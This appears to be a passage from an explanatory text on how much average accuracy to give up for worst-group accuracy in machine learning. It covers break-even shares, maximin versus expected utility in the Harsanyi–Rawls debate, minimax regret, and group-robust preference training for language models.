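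None of these corrections reduces the unavoidable loss. To reduce it, Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting features that make outcomes easier to predict, as well as more data from the groups that need better predictions. In the first example, a test that revealed each patient's group would let the model predict 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other, instead of 0.715 for both. The first group's loss would fall from 0.43 to 0.33 and the second's from 0.80 to 0.69. To lower the second group's loss further, the hospital would need a test that shows which patients in that group have the disease.

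## How to decide how much average accuracy to give up

Suppose a standard model is 96% accurate on the majority and 40% accurate on a minority, while a robust model scores 93% and 87%. Neither model is better on both groups, so the choice between them also depends on how common the minority will be in use and how much an error matters in each group.

### The break-even share

Let Δ_g be the change in accuracy on group g when the robust model replaces the standard one, and p_g the expected share of that group among future cases. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if

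$$\sum_g p_g\,\Delta_g > 0$$

In the example, accuracy falls by 3 points on the majority and rises by 47 on the minority. If the minority makes up a share p of future cases, the condition becomes

$$-3(1-p) + 47p > 0$$

which holds when p is above 3/50, or 6%. With two groups, the break-even share is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

The same calculation applies to the CelebA models of Sagawa and colleagues. The strongly penalized group DRO model was 45.6 points more accurate than default ERM on blond men and about 1.7 points less accurate on everyone else. The break-even share is a little under 4%, but blond men make up only 0.9% of the test photographs, so they would have to be about four times as common before group DRO raised average accuracy.

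Errors in the measured accuracies cause errors in the break-even share. If the minority's 47-point gain is measured on 180 test cases, its 95% interval runs from about 38 to 56 points, so the break-even share is between 5.1% and 7.3%. A one-point error in the majority's loss has a larger effect, moving the share to 4.1% or 7.8%. Majority test cases are usually plentiful, so a developer can measure that loss precisely.

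### Unequal costs and uncertain shares

If an error on group g has a cost c_g, the condition becomes

$$\sum_g p_g\,c_g\,\Delta_g > 0$$

When an error on the minority is five times as bad as one on the majority, the break-even share in the example drops from 6% to 1.3%. Errors are easiest to weight in label-attribute groups, because all errors within such a group are of the same kind. For an attribute-only group, the developer has to count false positives and false negatives separately. In the earlier example of a lower threshold for men, the classifier found 624 more blond men but wrongly labeled about 2,007 other men "blond". That change is worthwhile only if missing a blond man is more than 3.2 times as bad as wrongly labeling a man "blond".

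Some errors do no harm because they don't change any decision. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, describe an emergency room with a limited treatment and two types of patient. The first type has outcomes that are very hard to predict but almost never needs the treatment. The second type is easier to predict, but these patients' needs vary a lot. A method that looks for the change in population that most reduces accuracy would add patients of the first type, although the staff would struggle more with a crowd of the second. In tests on real data, Ren and colleagues found that different measures often led to substantially different worst-case populations. A developer whose model helps to allocate a scarce resource should therefore compare the quality of the resulting decisions as well as the accuracies.

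Future shares are often uncertain. Because the formula is linear in the shares, a developer who wants the fewest expected errors needs only the expected share. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the minority will make up 1% of cases and a 20% chance that it will make up 30%. The expected share is 6.8%, just above break-even. The robust model would lower average accuracy by 2.5 points in the first scenario and raise it by 12 points in the second, for an expected gain of 0.4 points.

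A developer who can change models later should do better than that by starting with the standard model and switching only if the minority grows, which gives an expected gain of 2.4 points. The developer must notice the growth early enough to switch. Staff can count patients over 75 as they arrive, but they can't count a label-attribute group until they learn the correct labels.

### Four models and five rules

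Developers can usually choose from more than two models. The next table adds two invented models to the example and assumes that the minority makes up 2% of cases. The last column gives the share the minority must exceed for each model to have a higher average accuracy than the model in the previous row.

| Model | Majority | Minority | Average | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96 | 40 | 94.9 | |
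| Mild | 95 | 75 | 94.6 | 2.8% |
| Robust | 93 | 87 | 92.9 | 14.3% |
| Extreme | 89 | 89 | 89.0 | 66.7% |

The robust model still overtakes the standard one when the minority's share reaches 6%, but the mild model is better than both until the share reaches 14.3%. A developer with a 10% minority who compared only the two original models would choose the robust one and give up more majority accuracy than necessary.

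Five common decision rules disagree about these models:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest expected accuracy | Standard |
| Highest worst-group accuracy (maximin) | Extreme |
| 90% weight on the average, 10% on the worst group | Mild |
| Smallest possible regret, whatever the minority's share | Robust |
| Highest worst-group accuracy with an average of at least 94% | Mild |

### Expected utility and maximin

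Expected-utility maximization means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. If all errors are equally bad, it gives the break-even rule. The economist John Harsanyi also defended it as a moral rule. If people chose a model before knowing which of its future cases they would be, with an equal chance of being any of them, the standard model would give them the best chance of a correct result. Under this rule, everyone's interests count equally, and no group gets priority because of its size or its current accuracy.

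In an average, however, small benefits to many people can outweigh a serious failure for a few. Among 10,000 cases, the standard model gets 98 more majority cases right than the mild model, and 70 fewer minority cases. It gets 28 more cases right overall, although it gets 60% of minority cases wrong. If people use the system repeatedly, the same individuals will suffer most of these errors. A defender of expected utility can answer that utility is not the same as accuracy. If a tenth error harms a person more than a first one, the developer should give it more weight.

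The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that this leads to absurd choices. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to an excellent one in Chicago. The plane might crash, so maximin requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Among classifiers, maximin likewise selects the extreme model, which gives up 4 points on the majority for 2 points on the minority, even if the minority is one case in a million. The minority does gain, so this isn't levelling down, but the majority's loss is very large compared with that gain.

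Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued in *A Theory of Justice* that a society should judge its basic institutions by how they treat the worst-off. Harsanyi imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even with the drug. A doctor who gave priority to the worst-off would treat the cancer patient, who benefits much less. Group DRO can similarly give the most weight to a group whose outcomes are too noisy for predictions to improve much.

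Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty, and gives reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. If that separation holds, the Chicago example counts only against the second. Rawls replied to the doctor example that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions and not for small decisions. Harsanyi found this reply inept, because a health service must also decide whether to favor the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. Even if Rawls is right, his argument offers little direct support for group DRO, since a single classifier is more like the doctor's decision than a constitution.

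Rawls also accepted that maximin is a poor guide to most uncertain choices. He thought it suited unusual situations, in which people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and risk intolerable outcomes if they choose otherwise. A tumor detector that misses 60% of the cases in one group might meet the last condition. That would be a reason to reject the standard model, but not a reason to raise worst-group accuracy from 87% to 89% by lowering the majority's accuracy.

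Even Harsanyi thought maximin useful as an approximation, for example in setting income taxes, because it needs few detailed comparisons between people. Worst-group accuracy is similarly convenient because it requires no estimate of each group's future share of cases. A developer can also make maximin less extreme by considering only plausible shares. If the minority will make up between 1% and 20% of cases, the robust model has the highest worst-case average accuracy, at 91.8%, and replaces the extreme model as the choice.

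### Extra weight for the worse-off

A less drastic rule gives the worst group some extra weight and still counts everyone else. Let χ be the weight on worst-group accuracy and 1 − χ the weight on the average:

$$\text{score} = (1-\chi)\,A_{\text{avg}} + \chi\,A_{\text{worst}}$$

The minority has the lowest accuracy, or ties for it, in all four models. The score is therefore the average accuracy of a population in which the minority's share is

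$$p' = \chi + (1-\chi)\,p$$

With χ = 10%, the developer treats a 2% minority as if it made up 11.8% of cases. This share is between the break-even shares of 2.8% and 14.3%, so under the rule the developer chooses the mild model. The developer would choose the standard model if χ were below 0.8%, the robust model if it were between 12.5% and 66%, and the extreme model if it were above 66%.

Unlike maximin, this rule takes into account how much the majority loses, and it can still justify a small overall loss for a large gain to people for whom the model works badly, which a plain average cannot. Its weakness is that developers have to choose χ by judgment because they cannot calculate what it should be. Expressing χ as a share at least makes that judgment concrete, because developers can ask whether it is reasonable to treat 2 minority cases in 100 as if they were 12.

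### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between a model's result and the best result any available model could have achieved in the same circumstances. The minimax regret rule is to choose the model whose largest possible regret is smallest. If each group could make up any share of the cases, a model's regret is always largest when all cases come from one group.

| Model | Regret if all cases are majority | Regret if all are minority | Largest regret |
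|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Mild | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Robust | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Extreme | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The robust model is preferable because it is never more than 3 points worse than the best choice. If the minority's share must lie between 1% and 20%, the mild model is preferable because it is then never more than 0.8 points worse than the best choice.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use regret, which is similar to the excess loss described earlier, to keep noise from determining the choice. In their first example, a model must estimate the mean of numbers from one of two sources. The first source always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. Only two estimates are available, and the loss is squared error.

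| Estimate | Loss, first source | Loss, second source | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the worst loss gives 0.6, which lowers the loss on the noisy source by 0.03 and raises it on the other source by 0.21. Minimax regret gives 0.3, because it subtracts the 0.25 of unavoidable loss on the noisy source.

Regret can also mislead. In another of their examples, three models have these losses, where ε is a tiny amount:

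| Model | Population 1 | Population 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret picks B, although C is far better on population 2 and almost as good on population 1. Agarwal and Zhang say that C, which a worst-case method would choose, is arguably the right choice here. The problem arises because A does much better than both B and C on population 1, which gives both of them a large regret there. If the developer removes A, which they would never use anyway, the largest regret of C falls to ε while that of B stays at 0.5, so the rule switches to C.

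Training for low regret also requires enough data. Agarwal and Zhang prove that their method's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most an amount proportional to B/√n, where n is the number of training examples and B is the largest factor by which a test population can multiply an example's weight. If the test population might consist entirely of a group that makes up 2% of the training data, B is 50. For a group that makes up 20%, B is 5, so the developer would need 100 times as many examples to get the same bound for the smaller group. For squared loss and suitable models, the bound improves to B/n, and the developer would need only ten times as many.

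*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing when nobody can assign probabilities, including minimax regret and maximin. A third, Laplace's principle, treats all the possibilities as equally likely. Applied to the two groups, it gives each half the weight, so a developer who follows it maximizes group-balanced accuracy and chooses the robust model. But the answer depends on how the developer draws the groups. Splitting the majority into three would cut the minority's weight from a half to a quarter.

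### A floor on the average

The last rule is to set a minimum for average accuracy and then maximize worst-group accuracy without going below it. This suits organizations that have already promised a certain overall performance, and everyone involved can understand it. The developer doesn't have to choose an abstract weight, although the average still depends on an expected mix of groups.

A small change in the floor can greatly change the result. With a 2% minority, a floor of 94.6% allows the mild model, but a floor of 94.7% leaves only the standard one, which is 35 points less accurate on the minority. The rule also accepts any loss of average accuracy the floor permits, even for a small benefit. With a floor of 89%, it picks the extreme model over the robust one, losing 3.9 points of average accuracy to gain 2 points on the minority. A developer can avoid both problems by looking at the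 models just above and below the floor before setting it.

### Uncertainty and fairness as separate reasons

A developer may want robustness because the mix of cases could change, or because a model that fails one group of people is unfair to them. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about the moral ideals behind their models of fair choice than about the correct use of decision theory. Better forecasts would not settle which ideal to adopt. For a classifier, they can resolve uncertainty about the group mix, but they don't determine how much priority a badly served group should have.

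Uncertainty and fairness can therefore justify giving up different amounts of average accuracy. If the developer knows that the minority will always make up 2% of cases, uncertainty is no reason to leave the standard model, but a fairness weight of 10% still favors the mild model and a weight of 25% favors the robust model. If the share is uncertain but the developer can switch models quickly, uncertainty justifies less caution, but the fairness concern is unchanged for the people whom the standard model serves badly until the switch.

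In other cases, only uncertainty about how common each group will be matters. A bird classifier that does poorly on waterbirds on land may fail if a new camera photographs many of them, but it isn't unfair to the birds. Both fairness and uncertainty may matter for patients at a hospital that supplied little training data.

Using one parameter for both fairness and the expected change in the mix risks counting the same concern twice. A developer can instead include the expected change in p and use χ only for fairness. If the minority is expected to grow from 2% to 5%, and fairness justifies a weight of 10%, the resulting share is 14.5%. That is just enough to favor the robust model, but neither adjustment would be enough alone.

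### Mixed objectives in preference training

Developers can also build the weight χ into training, as Ramesh, Hu and colleagues did for language models that learn from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Different groups may prefer different answers. According to *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), the standard method fits a single reward model to the pooled comparisons, so a group's influence grows with its share of the data. That share may differ from the group's share of users, which the break-even rule uses.

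Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

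Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before preference training, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the two models close together. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The robust method applies group DRO to this loss. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated and better-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization.)

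Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that this objective can be too conservative and lower average performance. Their alternative mixes the two goals:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

L_g is the loss on group g, and the developer chooses the weights μ_g. If the weights match the expected group shares, the first term is the ordinary average. If the weights are equal, it is a group-balanced average, which already favors small groups before χ has any effect. With five equally weighted groups and χ = 0.5, each group's total weight stays between 10% and 60%, so every group always affects training.

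They tested the purely robust version on Gemma-2B, a small language model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The task was to rank each country's most popular answer above a random alternative. Over five training runs, the robust method gave a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than the standard method, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. The two groups that did worst, which appear to be Egypt and Japan, were already behind before preference training began. Japan supplied more data than any other country, so a shortage of comparisons doesn't explain its low score.

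The prompts in this experiment name the country, so the model can give different answers to different groups. Average accuracy could fall more in a chatbot that doesn't know which group a user belongs to.

In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues found that when groups differed only in size, giving small groups more weight achieved much of the robust method's benefit. When groups were the same size but some had preferences that were harder to learn, this weighting did nothing, while the robust method still helped. The researchers expect the robust method to have no significant advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty. They leave open how to choose χ.

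Later work has looked for better ways to protect small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that maximizes the lowest group reward, performs poorly when some groups supply little data. The paper's own method learns features that the groups share, and it did better in almost all of the language experiments. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the reward model. It argues that the worst-case reward isn't always the right benchmark and uses regret instead.

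A developer can choose χ by training models at several values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and plotting average against worst-group accuracy on validation data. The best value is often just before the point where further gains in worst-group accuracy require large losses in average accuracy. If the results jump from one end of the frontier to the other, as in the shape-and-background example, the developer can reach the points in between by limiting each group's error.

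### Why a little robustness can be cheap

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, analyze how much robustness to use. Their method maximizes the average reward under the worst distribution near the training data, and a parameter δ sets how far that distribution may move. With δ = 0 the method is ordinary training. For small δ and large samples, and with a suitable scale for δ, their result simplifies to

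$$\text{mean} \approx m_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}K\delta^2 \qquad\qquad \text{variance} \approx v_0 - 2K\delta$$

where m₀ and v₀ are the mean and variance of the reward on new data under ordinary training, and K is a positive constant that depends on the problem. Halving δ halves the reduction in variance but cuts the loss in mean reward to a quarter.

This happens because ordinary training already maximizes the mean, and the curve is flat at its maximum, so a small step away hardly lowers the mean. The variance isn't at its minimum there, so the same step can reduce it noticeably.

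In an investment problem with 50 months of data on ten industries, δ = 3 lowered the estimated variance by 42% and the expected utility by only 0.07%. In a logistic regression for diagnosing breast cancer, δ = 0.2 lowered the variance by about 33% and slightly improved the mean. Gotoh and colleagues warn against choosing δ by a conventional confidence level. In the investment problem, levels of 90% to 99% gave a δ between 55 and 63, while the estimated trade-off suggested a value between 2 and 5.

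They estimate the trade-off by bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement.
2. Find the best decision for each candidate value of δ.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the reward on the original dataset.
4. Repeat many times, combine the results and plot the mean against the variance.

The theorem has assumptions that limit its use for worst-group accuracy. New cases must come from the same population as the training data, and the reward must be smooth and concave, which it is not for deep neural networks. The variance is also across individual cases, not groups. The theorem cannot apply directly to accuracy, because when each case is scored right or wrong, the variance is A(1 − A), where A is the average accuracy. When A is above 50%, the variance can fall only if A rises.

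The argument about the flat top applies to a smooth frontier between average and worst-group accuracy, such as the earlier one for a classifier turning between two features. It fails on a straight frontier, such as the one for a random choice between shape and background, because each equal gain in worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy by the same amount.

A small amount of robustness is unlikely to raise average accuracy much. Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, study a broad family of alternatives to ordinary training, including robust optimization and regularization. They prove that, without correct additional information about the problem, any improvement in expected performance over ordinary training becomes negligible relative to the remaining error as the dataset grows. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving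 Empirical Optimization* (2021) proves a related result for adjustments that shrink to zero as data accumulates. Both results assume that the population stays the same, so they don't argue against preparing for a different mix of groups.

### Better data, better models and human review

Lam and Wang also show that correct and relevant information can produce improvements that last as the dataset grows. A developer should therefore check whether better information could raise both average and worst-group accuracy before deciding how much average accuracy to give up.

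More data is the best remedy when a model does well on the minority group's training examples but badly on new ones. If the inputs don't separate the groups' cases, adding a new kind of input will help more than adding data.

A better base model can raise accuracy on every group, so it is worth trying early. The developer should tune several kinds of model, compare their group accuracies, and apply robust training or a threshold change to the best ones. If a group is already far behind before fine-tuning, as in the survey experiment with Gemma-2B, a base model that starts out more accurate on that group may help more than a larger χ.

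Referring cases to a person makes sense when few cases are doubtful and there is time to review them. If a minority group makes up 2% of cases and can be identified from the input, reviewers can handle that group while the standard model handles the rest. With reviewers who are 95% accurate on the group, average accuracy is 96.0% and worst-group accuracy is 95%, both higher than for any of the four models in the table.

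Blond men are harder to refer because the system doesn't know in advance who they are, and sending every man to a reviewer would mean checking 42% of CelebA's training photographs. But the developer could refer only the men whom the lower threshold newly labels "blond", about 2,630 of them (1.6% of the photographs), of whom 624 are blond. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time would correctly label about 590 of the blond men and wrongly label about 100 of the others "blond". Average accuracy would rise by 0.3 points, whereas the automatic threshold change lowered it by 0.85.

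The reviewers in this example must be right more than 76% of the time to raise average accuracy, because labeling all these men "not blond" is already correct for 76% of them. Which cases they review also matters, because a model that relies on a spurious feature can be confident when it is wrong. Referring only its least confident predictions may therefore miss many of the minority's errors and widen the gap between groups.
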